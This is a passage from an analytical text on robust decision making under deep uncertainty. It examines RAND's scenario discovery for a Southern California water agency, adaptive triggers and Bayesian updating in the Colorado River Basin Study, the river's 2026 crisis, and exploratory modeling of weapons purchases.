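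Analysts also have to keep the box simple. The Inland Empire model had eight uncertain inputs, so a box could have as many as 16 limits, which would make the scenario too complicated to plan around. They therefore drop limits that add little density, even if the result is slightly less accurate.

### What made the plan fail

According to RAND, the plan was likely to become very expensive when a sharp drop in rainfall came together with a large climate-driven cut in water imports and less rain soaking into the groundwater basin. A drier climate was not enough by itself, since rainfall also fell in all of the futures where the plan succeeded, about 80 of the 200.

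Lempert told a workshop in 2008 that these three factors explained 70% of the failures. If that figure is the coverage, the box contained about 84 of the 120 failures. His slides give no density, so they do not show how often the plan did not fail under the same three conditions. The 70% figure also deserves some caution because it comes from a talk.

Raucher and Raucher instead report that the three conditions came from nine scenarios in the agency's original plan, and that RAND could not find any small set of threats when it widened the search to more than 2,000 futures. But RAND describes 200 futures and nine strategies. Those make 1,800 runs, so the larger number may partly count strategies as well as futures.

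Scenario discovery can find a simple description of the failures only if one exists, so it may find none. Raucher and Raucher report that a long list of threats was of little use to the agency, which wanted a few things to watch. The same method was more useful to the Metropolitan Water District, where it identified a large loss of local supply as the greatest single threat to the district's plan.

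### Nine strategies compared

RAND's team compared nine strategies in the 200 futures. In the five static strategies, the agency would decide everything at the start. One kept the 2005 plan unchanged until 2040, three added some of the extra measures in the table, and one added all of them. In the four adaptive strategies, the agency would monitor its reserve, the gap between the water it could supply and the water people wanted, and would add efficiency measures and storm-water capture if the reserve's five-year average fell below a set level.

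The unchanged plan failed in nearly 120 futures. Letting it adapt reduced the failures to about 30, and combining early measures with later updates reduced them further. Adopting every measure at once removed almost all of them.

The fall from 120 failures to 30 is measured against an artificial baseline, in which the agency follows its 2005 plan unchanged for 35 years. The agency had prepared such plans every five years since 1985, according to its *2010 Urban Water Management Plan*, and the latest, *2025 Urban Water Management Plan* by Carlson, Waterman and colleagues (2026), came out in June 2026. Its real prospects were therefore probably closer to 30 failures than 120, though an ordinary revision might have come too late or added the wrong measures. This makes it more informative to compare adapting later with acting at once than with doing nothing.

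The agency expected many local measures, including efficiency, to cost less than imported water, so adopting more of them early reduced both the risk of shortages and the cost of supply. RAND called this position "fortuitous". The case is a weak test of RDM because an ordinary cost comparison would also have favored acting early. The model left out the main drawbacks of acting early, such as staff time and the political effort of persuading the community. RDM is more useful when a robust strategy costs more than the one that does best in the expected future, and planners must decide how much to pay for protection.

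The 200 futures were spread over the plausible combinations without regard to how likely each was, and none had more rain, so failure in 120 of them does not mean a 60% chance of failure.

### What the workshops measured

RAND presented its results at four workshops to managers and technical staff from the agency, local elected officials and members of the community, who filled in surveys during the workshops. The first three workshops compared conventional scenarios, probabilistic forecasts and scenario discovery. Lempert reports these typical answers to the surveys.

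| Statement | Conventional scenarios | Scenario discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Its results can be used in planning | Agree somewhat | Agree strongly |
| It shows how to improve the plan | Agree somewhat | Agree somewhat |
| It is easy to explain to decision-makers | Agree somewhat | Disagree strongly |

Participants found scenario discovery more useful but much harder to explain. It also prompted discussions of adaptive strategies. Raucher and Raucher describe the overall difference in usefulness as slight, and report that decision-makers found the charts difficult and needed a consultant to interpret them.

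Participants in the fourth workshop saw the nine strategies. Afterwards, 35% thought the consequences of bad climate change were more serious than they had believed, and 40% thought bad outcomes for the agency were more likely, but 75% had more confidence in the planners' ability to manage the effects. Support for early efficiency measures also rose. Lempert concludes that it is important to present possible responses along with the uncertainty. That seems sensible, since a list of 120 ways to fail could easily have left people feeling helpless.

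The 40% figure is a little worrying. RDM gives no probabilities, so it gave participants no direct reason to revise their estimate of how likely a bad outcome was. They may have learned about a threat they had overlooked, which would be a good reason to raise their estimate. But they had also seen charts in which the plan failed in well over half of the futures, all of them dry, and some may have mistaken that share for a probability.

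The surveys are weak evidence about RDM in general. RAND developed the method, presented it and measured the response. Lempert gives percentages without the number of respondents, and no comparison group spent the same time on another method. The surveys mostly recorded opinions, and a person who feels better able to plan may not plan any better. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documented the workshops partly to help refine the approach, and the surveys are better suited to that purpose than to proving that it works. The complaint about difficulty is more credible than the praise, because RAND had nothing to gain from reporting it.

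Richard Atwater, who ran the agency at the time, also said he could not tell whether support for the plan had grown because of the results or because a respected organisation had led the discussion. The first three workshops partly address this doubt, since RAND presented the conventional scenarios too and participants still rated scenario discovery as more useful for planning. But the rise in support came after the fourth workshop, which had no such comparison.

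### What the agency did

Accounts differ on how the study affected the agency's decisions. Lempert says it helped the agency decide to invest more in efficiency soon and adapt later as needed. According to RAND, the agency used the results to explain the benefits of its existing plan and the reasons for going further. Raucher and Raucher say decision-makers expanded and accelerated their investments in recycled water and groundwater desalination because of the RDM results, but later in the same case study they say the extra analysis did not affect the final decision.

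The agency's later actions were broadly consistent with RAND's advice. By 2010 it had a new long-term efficiency plan, an updated plan for refilling the groundwater basin and a business plan for recycled water. But the agency served a fast-growing region with little water of its own, so it had good reasons to do all of this anyway. The recycling plan also dates from 2007, before RAND published the study.

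At the end of the study, the agency chose conventional scenario planning for its future work, mainly because RDM was harder and more expensive. Much of that expense comes from building the simulation. Brandon Goshi, a manager at the Metropolitan Water District, told Raucher and Raucher that RDM would have taken a great deal of money and labour if his organisation had needed to start from scratch.

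But the agency later returned to the approach. RAND did some of the modelling for the agency's *Integrated Water Resources Plan* (2016), which used WEAP again, this time with 106 climate scenarios. In these scenarios, temperatures rose by 0.5–3.5°F by 2040, with no clear trend in rainfall. The plan's guiding principle was "to plan for a deeply uncertain future and develop a robust strategy". The agency was evidently still testing its options in many futures, which may be a better sign of the study's influence than any single investment.

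### Ranges, thresholds and boxes

The results of scenario discovery depend on the ranges that analysts choose for the inputs. Suppose analysts add 100 runs with increasing rainfall to the invented example, and none of them fail. The share of runs that fail drops from 50% to 25%, but the box keeps its coverage of 72% and its density of 90%, because it contains none of the new runs. The description of the failures is therefore less sensitive to the chosen ranges than the share of runs that fail, but it could still change, because more severe droughts would add new failures, perhaps with different causes.

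Raucher and Raucher's case study contains a possible example. One passage describes the dangerous combination as low rainfall, reduced imports and less water soaking into the ground, while another describes it as a dry climate, more extreme storms and a lack of recycled water. The two versions overlap, because heavy storms also reduce the amount of water that soaks in, but the agency would watch its imports under the first and its recycling programme under the second. The most likely explanation is that they come from searches that were set up differently.

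Analysts can start with ranges wider than anyone considers likely and then check whether the same limits appear with narrower ones. They can repeat the search on random subsets of the runs, where a limit that keeps disappearing is probably noise. They can also test whether each limit raises the density by more than chance would. These checks don't help with an input that nobody thought to vary, and all 200 Inland Empire futures came from a single simulation model.

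The failure threshold is a choice too. With a limit of $3.75 billion, a future that costs $3.76 billion and one that costs $5.3 billion both count as failures. The number of failures also depends on the assumed cost of a shortage. RAND's team assumed that the agency would cover shortages by buying extra imports at about 2.5 times the current price. If no extra water were for sale in a severe drought, the true cost could be much higher and more futures would fail.

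The simplest remedy is to repeat the search with several thresholds and prices and see whether the conditions and the ranking of strategies change. Another is to define failure by regret, so that a strategy fails only in futures where a different choice would have helped. If imports became so expensive that every strategy cost more than $3.75 billion, a fixed limit would class them all as failures, even though no choice could have kept costs below it. But because regret depends on the options compared, analysts would have to repeat the search whenever someone proposed a new strategy.

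PRIM's boxes also have sides parallel to the axes, which often don't match the shape of the region where a plan fails. Suppose that rainfall loss and import loss each run from 0 to 1, with futures spread evenly over both, and that the plan fails when they add up to more than 1. The failures then fill a triangle containing half of the futures. A box with both losses above 0.5 has 100% density but only 50% coverage. Lowering both limits to 0.3 raises coverage to 82% and reduces density to 84%. No box gets both to 100%.

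An analyst who suspects this can add the total loss as a new input, and a single limit on that total then separates the failures perfectly. If nobody can guess the right combination, statistical software can rotate the axes before the search, so the box sits at an angle to the original inputs. If the failures form separate groups, the analyst can use several boxes or a decision tree, which splits the runs by one input at a time. These remedies usually make the scenario harder to describe. A water manager can repeat "rainfall and imports both fall sharply" to a board, but not a limit on 0.6 times one input plus 0.8 times another. The workshop participants already found the ordinary version hard to explain.

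## Adaptive planning on the Colorado River

Southern California imports some of its water from the Colorado River, which supplies almost 40 million people in seven US states, as well as farms and cities in Mexico. In 2010 the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the river's main dams, and the seven states began studying water supply and demand up to 2060. After a trial with RAND, Reclamation decided to use RDM for the parts of the study on failures and remedies.

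Legal claims to the Colorado River's water slightly exceed its average natural flow, which is what the river would carry if nobody took water out. A 1922 agreement gives 7.5 million acre-feet a year to the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the same amount to the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). A 1944 treaty gives Mexico another 1.5 million, bringing the total to 16.5 million. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study* (2012) puts the average natural flow of the whole basin over the past century at about 16.4 million acre-feet (20 cubic kilometres) a year. The shortfall has been manageable because the Upper Basin does not use its full share and because two very large reservoirs, Lake Powell upstream and Lake Mead downstream, store water from wet years.

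### How the study built 23,508 futures

The modelling in the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Basin Water Supply and Demand Study Technical Report G* (2012) uses streamflow sequences from four sources. It combines each sequence with six demand scenarios and two sets of rules for running the reservoirs after 2026, which gives twelve futures per sequence.

| Source of streamflow | Assumption about the river | Sequences | Futures |
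|---|---|---|---|
| Historical records | Flow varies as it did over the past century | 103 | 1,236 |
| Ancient climate evidence | Flow varies as it did over nearly 1,250 years, with wider swings | 1,244 | 14,928 |
| A blend of the two | Wet and dry spells follow the ancient pattern, but flows are closer in size to modern ones | 500 | 6,000 |
| Climate models | The climate warms, and rain, snow and flow change with it | 112 | 1,344 |

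The demand scenarios ranged from slow to rapid growth, with different assumptions about technology and environmental values. There were two sets of rules because the 2007 guidelines on sharing shortages and running the two lakes together were due to expire in 2026. In half of the futures the guidelines continued to 2060, and in the other half the lakes went back to the arrangements that would have applied without them.

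If every future had counted equally, ancient climate evidence would have supplied 64% of the total and climate models under 6%, because the ancient evidence contained more sequences. The analysts therefore repeated some sequences at random until each source had the same weight. This is model averaging with equal weights, and it affects any estimate of how often the system fails. For example, if a plan failed in 60% of the climate-model futures and 10% of the rest, it would fail in 13% of all futures before the adjustment and 22.5% after it.

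RDM has no rule for choosing these weights. But when the analysts tried other weights, the conditions that led to failure changed only modestly. This supports the idea that scenario discovery is less sensitive than a count of failures to the mix of futures.

### What varied and what stayed fixed

People often recommend RDM as a way to handle structural uncertainty, and the Colorado study did vary part of the structure. The historical source assumes that the river has a stable long-term pattern and that a century of records is enough to describe it. The ancient source keeps the first assumption but not the second. The climate models don't assume a stable pattern. These are different kinds of model, much like the constant average and the downward drift in the example of the town's reservoir.

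The analysts tested a plan that adopted every feasible measure as soon as it became available. Under this plan, Lake Mead still fell below an elevation of 1,000 feet between 2041 and 2060 in some climate-model futures, but in none of the futures based on the historical record or the blended source. An agency that planned only from past flows, even very old ones, would have concluded that the measures were enough.

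Everything calculated from the inflow came from one simulation, the Colorado River Simulation System. It tracks 12 reservoirs and more than 400 water users month by month, and sets water releases using "if–then" rules. The two sets of operating rules varied its structure slightly, but its representation of the basin was the same in all 23,508 futures.

That map contained a known error. The model assigns the demand of users on small Upper Basin tributaries to the larger rivers those tributaries feed, where water is easier to find. As a result, according to the Bureau of Reclamation, it "consistently and significantly" underestimates Upper Basin shortages. It also makes some remedies look better than they are, because saving water in a large city does nothing for a farm on a separate creek. Running another 20,000 futures through the model could not have revealed this error, which people found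 because they knew the basin.

So with RDM, the analysts varied the structure only where they already had rival models that they could feed into the simulation as inputs. To vary the rest of the structure, they would have had to run a second model of the basin and check whether the same strategies failed in both.

### The conditions for failure

The study defined failure separately for several goals. For the Lower Basin, the main failure was Lake Mead falling below 1,000 feet at least once by 2060, which happened in 47% of the futures if nobody took new measures. Scenario discovery reduced these to two conditions that had to occur together:

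- The long-term average flow is below 15 million acre-feet a year.
- The driest eight-year period averages below 13 million.

The analysts measured both flows near Lee Ferry, the point in Arizona where the Upper Basin's water passes to the Lower. The first limit is only slightly below the historical average there, so the Lower Basin was in danger even without a large change in the climate. In the warmer futures, the flow could be low enough to cause failure even if rain and snow were a few per cent above the historical average.

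A second failure was a "Lee Ferry deficit", in which less than 75 million acre-feet pass that point in ten years. The limits were tighter here, at a long-term average of 13.8 million acre-feet and an eight-year average of 11.2 million. This box had 85% coverage and 87% density, and neither demand nor the operating rules made much difference to it. Nineteen per cent of futures had such a deficit, so about 3% of all futures had a deficit but fell outside the box.

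The 47% is a share of equally weighted futures, and Reclamation warned that its results were not probabilities. Readers still took some of them for forecasts. In the climate-model futures, the median decline in average flow was about 9%, although some of the models showed flow increasing. John Fleck, who writes the water blog Inkstain, complained that he often saw the median described as a prediction. The news site Circle of Blue, for example, reported that the study "forecasts" a decline of 8.7%.

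### Four portfolios of measures

The public sent in about 160 ideas, which the analysts merged into a shorter list of measures with estimated costs, yields and starting dates. Participants then built four portfolios from these measures. The last column of the table shows how far Lake Powell's water level falls by 2060 in a future where the lake is lower than in 90% of the others. Without any portfolio, it falls 218 feet.

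| Portfolio | What it includes | Possible yield by 2060 (million acre-feet a year) | Fall in Lake Powell (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, inclusive | Everything in B or C | 6.3 | 82 |
| B, reliability | Proven and dependable measures, including more desalination and imported water | 5.6 | 96 |
| C, environment | Measures that use little energy or leave more water in the river | 4.7 | 123 |
| D, common options | Only the measures in both B and C | 4.0 | 145 |

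In futures with declining supply, A and B best protected Lake Mead and cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. C cost between $4.75 billion and $5.25 billion a year and protected the lake less well. D limited costs but reduced the risk less. Circle of Blue's *Major Federal Study Sets Foundation for Colorado River Basin's Future* gives an overall cost range of $2 billion to $7 billion a year and advises using the figures only to compare options because they are so uncertain.

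D is attractive because people who disagreed about A could still support it. Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012), in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges*, name urban conservation, agricultural conservation and groundwater desalination among the measures that helped consistently. The parties could start on these without agreeing about the climate, which is the aim of "agree on decisions" analysis. But these first steps would not necessarily be enough.

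### Signposts and triggers

Adopting all of Portfolio A at once would have cost $7.9 billion a year, even in futures wet enough to make much of it unnecessary. The study therefore simulated the portfolios as adaptive strategies. Each year, the program checked lake levels and average flow over the previous five years, and added measures only if these crossed set thresholds. The analysts chose the thresholds by looking for conditions that tended to come before each failure.

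| Failure to prevent | Warning time | Lake level that acts as a trigger | Five-year average flow (million acre-feet a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mead below 1,000 feet | 3 years | Mead at 1,040 feet | 13.35 |
| Lower Basin short by over 1 million acre-feet in two years | 3 years | Mead at 1,060 feet | 13.51 |
| Lower Basin short by over 1.5 million acre-feet in five years | 3 years | Mead at 1,075 feet | 13.51 |
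| Lee Ferry deficit | 5 years | Powell at 3,490 feet | 12.39 |

Suppose Lake Mead drops to 1,035 feet after five years in which flow averaged 13 million acre-feet. The program starts the next available measure that would help Lake Mead, then adds others until they yield at least 100,000 acre-feet a year. It can start at most four measures a year across the basin, and it never cancels one. The new water makes the lake less likely to cross the trigger again, which limits overbuilding.

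In the Upper Basin, the trigger for more action was the first serious shortage, because flow there varies too much from year to year to allow such a warning.

The warning times are also much shorter than the time needed to build most of the measures. The study estimated that if planning began in 2013, a groundwater desalination plant could open in 2021 at the earliest, an ocean desalination plant in California in 2031, and a scheme to import water from the Missouri River in 2041. The simulation assumed that planning and construction began in 2013 for every measure, so each was ready by its earliest date and the program could switch it on when needed. The analysts admitted that this was unrealistic. A real agency that waited for the 1,040-foot trigger before starting an eight-year project would get its water about five years too late.

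An adaptive strategy therefore requires spending on designs, permits and perhaps land before any trigger is reached. The study's adaptive strategies look cheaper and more effective than real ones would be, because the study assumes this preparation is done on time for every measure.

### Regret under fixed and adaptive strategies

Evan Bloom, a member of the RAND team, extended the analysis in 2015 by varying the triggers. More aggressive triggers led to earlier investment, so the system failed in fewer futures, but the range of possible costs was wider.

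Bloom measured regret in water instead of money, as the extra annual supply a strategy would have needed to keep Lake Mead at 1,000 feet. This is a harsher standard than comparing a strategy with the best one available, since no strategy met it in the driest futures. Bloom also penalized strategies for building more than a future required.

The fixed strategy of keeping current management had the highest regret when flow was low, and the fixed strategy of adopting every measure at once had the highest regret when flow was high. The adaptive strategies had more balanced regret across these conditions, but still led to too little building in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. Five years of low flow can be the start of a long decline or a temporary dry spell, and no trigger can reliably distinguish the two.

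No strategy was best in every future. A planner who expected a severe decline would want the aggressive triggers, while one who expected a milder decline could save money with the cautious ones. RDM had narrowed the options, but the choice among them still depended on beliefs about the climate.

### Updating beliefs with Bayes' rule

Bloom introduced those beliefs after scenario discovery had sorted the futures into a few groups, so a planner had to judge the chances of only three possibilities: declining supply, severely declining supply, and everything else. New flow measurements then update these probabilities by Bayes' rule, as in Bayesian model averaging, but with the three groups in place of the models.

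In Bloom's example, a planner in 2012 assigns a 50% probability to declining supply, 25% to severe decline and 25% to everything else. Flow stays near its historical average until 2020, then drops decade by decade until it averages about 12 million acre-feet, which counts as severe decline. By 2040 the planner has ruled out "everything else" but is still not certain that the decline is severe.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a very dry decade has a 30% chance under declining supply, 40% under severe decline and 5% otherwise. The table compares two planners who see the same two dry decades.

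| | Declining | Severely declining | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| First planner, at the start | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| After one dry decade | 57% | 38% | 5% |
| After two | 53% | 47% | under 1% |
| Second planner, at the start | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| After one dry decade | 26% | 70% | 4% |
| After two | 22% | 78% | under 1% |

Both planners soon stop believing that the old climate persists, because the data would be very unlikely if it did. They continue to disagree widely about how bad the decline is, because the data are almost as likely under one kind of decline as under the other. After twenty years of shared evidence, most of the disagreement still comes from their starting beliefs.

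The calculation also treats the two decades as separate pieces of evidence. *Informing Adaptive Strategies for the Colorado Basin* (2016) calls the method a "naïve-Bayes' model", which treats observations as independent given the scenario. Droughts can last longer than a decade. If both dry decades belong to a single drought, the second adds less information than the table implies, and the planners will be too confident.

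### A 30% chance of severe decline

Bloom then worked out which strategy would be best for different combinations of the three probabilities. If the probability of severe decline reached about 30%, the measures in the study would probably not be enough, and the basin would need more radical changes such as new prices, water markets or new technology. The first planner starts at 25% and passes that threshold after one dry decade.

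This is how the analysis combines probabilities with RDM. Planners judge the probabilities only after the simulations, and they mainly need to know whether a probability is above or below a threshold. After one dry decade, the two planners in the table disagree by 32 percentage points about severe decline, yet both should conclude that the existing measures are inadequate. Similarly, the town deciding whether to enlarge its reservoir mainly needs to know whether the probability is above or below its break-even point of one in three.

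The 30% threshold is approximate because it depends on the listed measures, their estimated costs and a single river simulation. Bayes' rule can also shift probability only among the groups on the list. But if a planner's estimate is near 30%, it makes sense to start work on the radical options, since they will probably take the longest to prepare.

Bloom turned the results into a timetable. In one example path, managers would add 2.1 million acre-feet a year of new supply or savings by 2030 and then review the evidence. If flow and beliefs indicated severe decline, they would raise this to more than 3.6 million during the following decade. The trigger starts a formal review rather than automatic construction, which lets people consider things the model leaves out but also lets them delay the decision.

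### The river in 2026

In 2023, the Bureau of Reclamation began work on replacements for the river's expiring operating rules. Its *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations* describes six alternatives and a long consultation that did not produce a consensus on long-term operations. Myskow (2026), in *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River*, reported that by the summer of 2026 the river was in its worst water year on record and talks between the states were deadlocked.

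On 21 August the federal government issued its own plan. According to the Interior Department (2026), it combines a ten-year framework that allows a broad range of operations with detailed guidelines for 2027 and 2028 only. Hager (2026) reports in *None for Utah, but big cuts for Arizona* that the cuts fall on Arizona, California and Nevada, and that the Phoenix and Tucson areas lose the most. The Upper Basin states face no mandatory cuts for now, but KSL reports in *Feds release long-awaited new plan for Lake Powell, Lake Mead* that they may voluntarily give up as much as 200,000 acre-feet.

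Both lakes reached record lows that month. *Shrinking Lake Powell and Lake Mead Water Levels Spark New Record* (Trapnell, 2026) reported Lake Powell at 3,518 feet and Lake Mead at 1,038 at the end of September. Autumn storms then raised Powell by about 23 feet. In November, Powell was at 28% of capacity and Mead at 27%, according to Focal News' *Colorado River Floods Lift Lake Powell 23 Feet* (2026). The two together had been at 52% when the Basin Study came out. Reclamation expected Mead to lose its gains by March and to be 19 to 27 feet lower by the next summer, leaving it about 15 to 25 feet above the study's failure line.

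Lake Mead had thus dropped below the 1,040-foot level in the study's trigger, though the trigger also requires a low five-year flow. The lake had not yet failed by the study's definition. In the simulations without new measures, it failed by 2026 in 13% of the futures. One outcome cannot confirm or refute that figure, particularly since it was not meant as a probability.

Events in 2026 exposed a gap in the triggers, which the study had set only for failures of water supply. Lake Powell's trigger was 3,490 feet, which is also the lowest level at which Glen Canyon Dam can generate electricity. Federal managers acted well before that point. They released extra water from a reservoir upstream to support Lake Powell and, as Focal News reports, favoured it to Lake Mead's detriment. They were protecting the dam as well as water deliveries, and triggers based only on delivery failures would have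 come too late to protect the dam.

### How the methods entered later planning

Reclamation kept working on these methods after 2012. It funded research in which an algorithm generated operating rules for Lake Mead and scored them on eight objectives for both basins, described in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Establishing a Framework for Robust Planning in the Colorado River Basin*. *Decision Science Can Help Address the Challenges of Long-Term Planning* (Smith, Zagona and colleagues, 2022), which had several Reclamation authors, explained how such work could contribute to future planning. This is good evidence that the agency prepared to use the methods, but weaker evidence that the methods determined the plan it issued in 2026.

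The newer research corrected an important limitation of the Basin Study. In 2012 the analysts treated the rules after 2026 as an uncertainty outside the planners' control, with just two possible values. But the rules were also a lever, because the federal government and the states together could change them. Neither of the study's two cases matched what happened in 2026, and its four portfolios contained no new way of sharing a shortage. The newer research searches for better rules, which moves them from the uncertainties to the levers in the XLRM table. It still uses the same river simulation, so the robustness of those rules depends on the simulation's accuracy.

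The 2026 plan somewhat resembles an adaptive strategy, since it fixes the details for two years and leaves room to change them within a ten-year framework. It is closer to Bloom's formal reviews than to automatic triggers. The resemblance may owe more to politics than to RDM, because a government that cannot get seven states to agree on ten years of cuts has other reasons to set cuts for only two years.

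### Why the states still disagreed

The Basin Study was meant to give the states a common technical basis for negotiation. Reclamation said in the introduction that the study was not meant to choose a solution. The states had helped build the scenarios and review the model, but fourteen years after the study they could not agree on who should use less water. Their involvement should have made this a favourable case for the idea that people can agree on decisions without agreeing on forecasts.

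Better climate evidence would not have settled that question. Suppose one plan costs Arizona 20 units of regret and Utah none, while another costs each of them 12. A basin-wide measure would favour the first plan because its total is lower, 20 against 24, but Arizona would have good reason to reject it. Analysts can make the negotiation clearer by reporting regret for each state separately. Choosing between the plans still requires a view about what the states owe each other, and the 1922 agreement, later law and present need may support different answers.

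Kalra and colleagues' wider definition of deep uncertainty includes this kind of disagreement about how to value outcomes. Measures that add supply can sometimes avoid the disagreement by leaving less of a shortage to divide. That was easier in 2012, when the reservoirs were half full and many projects were still possible, than in 2026, when the quickest remaining way to protect the lakes was to give some users less water.

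## Weapons purchases for wars that cannot be predicted

The methods that Reclamation used on the Colorado grew out of military planning. In the early 1980s RAND was running large computer simulations of combat to inform decisions about strategy and weapons, and its analysts disagreed about whether anyone should trust the simulations. Military planners have no equivalent of the century of records available to water planners, and they also face an enemy who can study their plan and respond to it.

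### The dispute over combat simulations

In April 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, and Britain sent a fleet to retake them. Everyone knew which forces each side had, and the long voyage left time for analysis. RAND's skeptics challenged the simulations' advocates to predict how the war would go. The advocates declined, saying their models were for insight, not predictions. The skeptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

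RAND's Steven Bankes (1992) distinguished two uses of a model in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*. A predictive model stands in for the real system. Engineers can rely on a digital wind tunnel, for example, because they can compare its results with experiments. No one can test a model of World War III this way, so running one shows only what follows from its assumptions. Bankes called this second use exploratory modeling. RAND's *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) restates the distinction and describes predictive models as a way to consolidate knowledge into a package.

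Bankes illustrated the danger of confusing the two with an invented story. The heads of the US armed forces commission the best combat simulation they can get. It includes every factor that might matter, grows to several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs, so its operators can run only a few cases. When critics find unrealistic results, programmers add more detail. The project eventually collapses, and work on a successor begins immediately. The builders' mistake is to treat added detail, which makes the model look more realistic, as evidence that its outcomes are right.

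Bankes preferred many small models, including ones with different structures, to one large model, and would add detail only where a simpler model had shown that it mattered. Analysts use these models to build an argument instead of a forecast. For example, if a plan succeeds even when they make every doubtful assumption unfavorable to it, they don't need to know the true values.

On this view, the skeptics had chosen the wrong test, because British commanders needed help deciding which forces to bring and how to use them. Britain won, but its losses included a ship hit in an unexpectedly effective anti-ship missile attack. Analysts who varied the missiles' effectiveness could have shown how much the British plan depended on it, without knowing the true figure. This would have helped only if someone had thought to vary that input, which is easier to suggest in hindsight. The skeptics' question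 still has some merit, because people can hardly score an insight after a war the way they can score a forecast. Bankes wanted arguments that readers could inspect without trusting the computer, which would at least let them check the logic.

### Assumption-Based Planning

RAND developed a simpler method, Assumption-Based Planning, to help the US Army revise its plans after the Cold War. Planners start with a written plan and look for its load-bearing assumptions, the ones that would make the plan fail if they were wrong. Many of these are implicit. The planners then judge which assumptions are vulnerable, meaning they could fail during the plan's lifetime.

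Suppose an air force intends to rely on a satellite-guided bomb and assumes that no enemy can jam the signal. That assumption is both load-bearing and vulnerable, and the planners can respond in three ways:

- Shaping actions make the assumption less likely to fail. The air force could pay for guidance that resists jamming.
- Hedging actions are available if the assumption starts to fail. The air force could switch to laser-guided bombs, provided it has kept a factory open.
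- Signposts show whether the assumption is failing. The air force could count the jammers that appear in rivals' exercises.

The method needs no simulation, so it can deal with structural assumptions that no model contains. An engineer who knew the Colorado basin could have used it to question how the river model handled small tributaries. But the method depends on people noticing what they take for granted, and it has no equivalent of coverage to show how much they have missed. Armed forces partly make up for this with red teams, independent groups that look for ways to defeat a plan.

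### The 1990s weapon mix study

In the mid-1990s the Pentagon was studying which weapons to buy for attacks deep inside enemy territory. Brooks, Bankes and Bennett (1997) used a version of this problem in *Weapon Mix and Exploratory Analysis* to show the Air Force, which funded them, how exploratory analysis differs from standard analysis. They ran both kinds of analysis themselves on a sample scenario, a war in Southwest Asia in 2001, so their "standard" result is an illustration and not the Pentagon's finding.

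The analysts' model assigned aircraft and weapons to targets in the way that would finish the campaign fastest. With best estimates for every input, the campaign took 22 days and used 15,502 of "Weapon 1", 6,960 of "Weapon 2" and 5,003 of "Weapon 3". The analysts then varied Weapon 1's reliability, the number of flights per day and the number of aircraft arriving in the region. The length of the campaign changed smoothly, but the recommended purchases changed erratically. As Weapon 1 became less reliable, the recommended number of them fell, then rose, then fell again.

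Brooks and colleagues took the best mix for each of three levels of reliability and tested it at the other two. Without this test, someone might conclude that the model was broken, that its inputs had to be far more precise, or that the Air Force should buy enough of everything to be safe. Acting on any of these conclusions would be expensive.

| Mix (Weapons 1, 2 and 3) | Days at 90% reliability | Days at 85% | Days at 80% |
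|---|---|---|---|
| Best at 90%: 12,781, 9,570 and 5,794 | 22 | 22 | 23 |
| Best at 85%: 12,927, 9,617 and 5,206 | 22 | 22 | 23 |
| Best at 80%: 12,446, 10,291 and 6,101 | 22 | 22 | 23 |

The mixes differed by only a fraction of a day. The model reported only the fastest, and a small change in the inputs was enough to change which one that was. With the original inputs, a wider search found 196 mixes that finished in 22 or 23 days. Some needed far fewer of Weapon 1, and a planner could choose among them by cost or risk. Some also did equally well whether Weapon 1 was 100% or 90% reliable, so a planner who chose one of those didn't need to know the exact reliability within that range.

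The explorations took 1,150 model runs, four or five days on up to 13 workstations, and ten weeks of analysts' time. But the nine results in the table are enough to explain much of the puzzle. They show that regret rounds to zero days for every mix in every column. An ordinary sensitivity analysis would have shown that the jumps didn't matter if it had measured regret instead of only recalculating the best mix. The larger search added the range of alternatives.

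The study also did not vary the model's structure. It used one model, which left out aircraft losses in every run. Brooks and colleagues suggested running several rival models and choosing a mix of weapons that does well in all of them, so that nobody has to decide which model is right. This is the closest any of them came to Bankes's earlier proposal, but they did not try it, and a mix that satisfies every model may not exist.

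### Replenishing stocks over twenty years

In a dissertation at RAND's graduate school, Loeb (2005) criticised the Pentagon for predicting its need for guided weapons from a few specific scenarios and for not building cost into the analysis. Loeb combined exploratory modeling with robust decision making to find affordable mixes of weapons that did well across a variety of possible wars.

Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, simulated a series of wars instead of a single one. A fast model assigned air-launched weapons to targets, and a "scenario generator" produced many thousands of plausible twenty-year series of campaigns. The analysts first compared a broad range of weapon mixes, then tested some that looked more robust. The report examines one of these, "Big+Deter-Mixed", in a moderate and an extreme scenario. They found a strategy that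 was robust over a wide range of futures. Its robustness depended on the rules for replacing used weapons after each campaign as well as on the planners' intended mix.

To see why the rules matter, suppose an air force has 1,000 each of weapons A and B. It uses 800 of A and 200 of B in its first war, and can afford 600 new weapons before the next one.

| Rule for new purchases | Stock before the second war | Second war needs 700 of A | Second war needs 1,000 of B |
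|---|---|---|---|
| Split them evenly | 500 A, 1,100 B | Too few | Enough |
| Refill the emptier stock first | 800 A, 800 B | Enough | Too few |

Both rules start with the same mix, so they would count as one strategy in a study that compared only mixes. Neither rule is always better. A replenishment rule is a small adaptive strategy in which the remaining stock is the signpost. It has to be tested over several wars because a single war ends before anyone restocks.

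Lempert and colleagues called their study a proof of concept and suggested how the Pentagon might fit RDM into its planning. No clear public evidence shows that it has shaped a real munitions budget, but defense planning is partly secret, so any influence could be hard to see. Actual budgets do not look much like a steady replenishment rule, and a rule that looks robust in simulation offers little protection if the budget process overrides it. According to the defense website War on the Rocks, officials have long taken money from munitions to fix problems elsewhere, and funding for 80 missile and munitions programs sometimes changed by more than 50% from one year to the next.

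Brookings' *Do low munitions inventories invite aggression?* (2026) cites Pentagon officials on how the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have affected US weapons stocks. The United States has fired about half of its stock of some offensive weapons, such as Tomahawk cruise missiles.

### Why adoption has been slow

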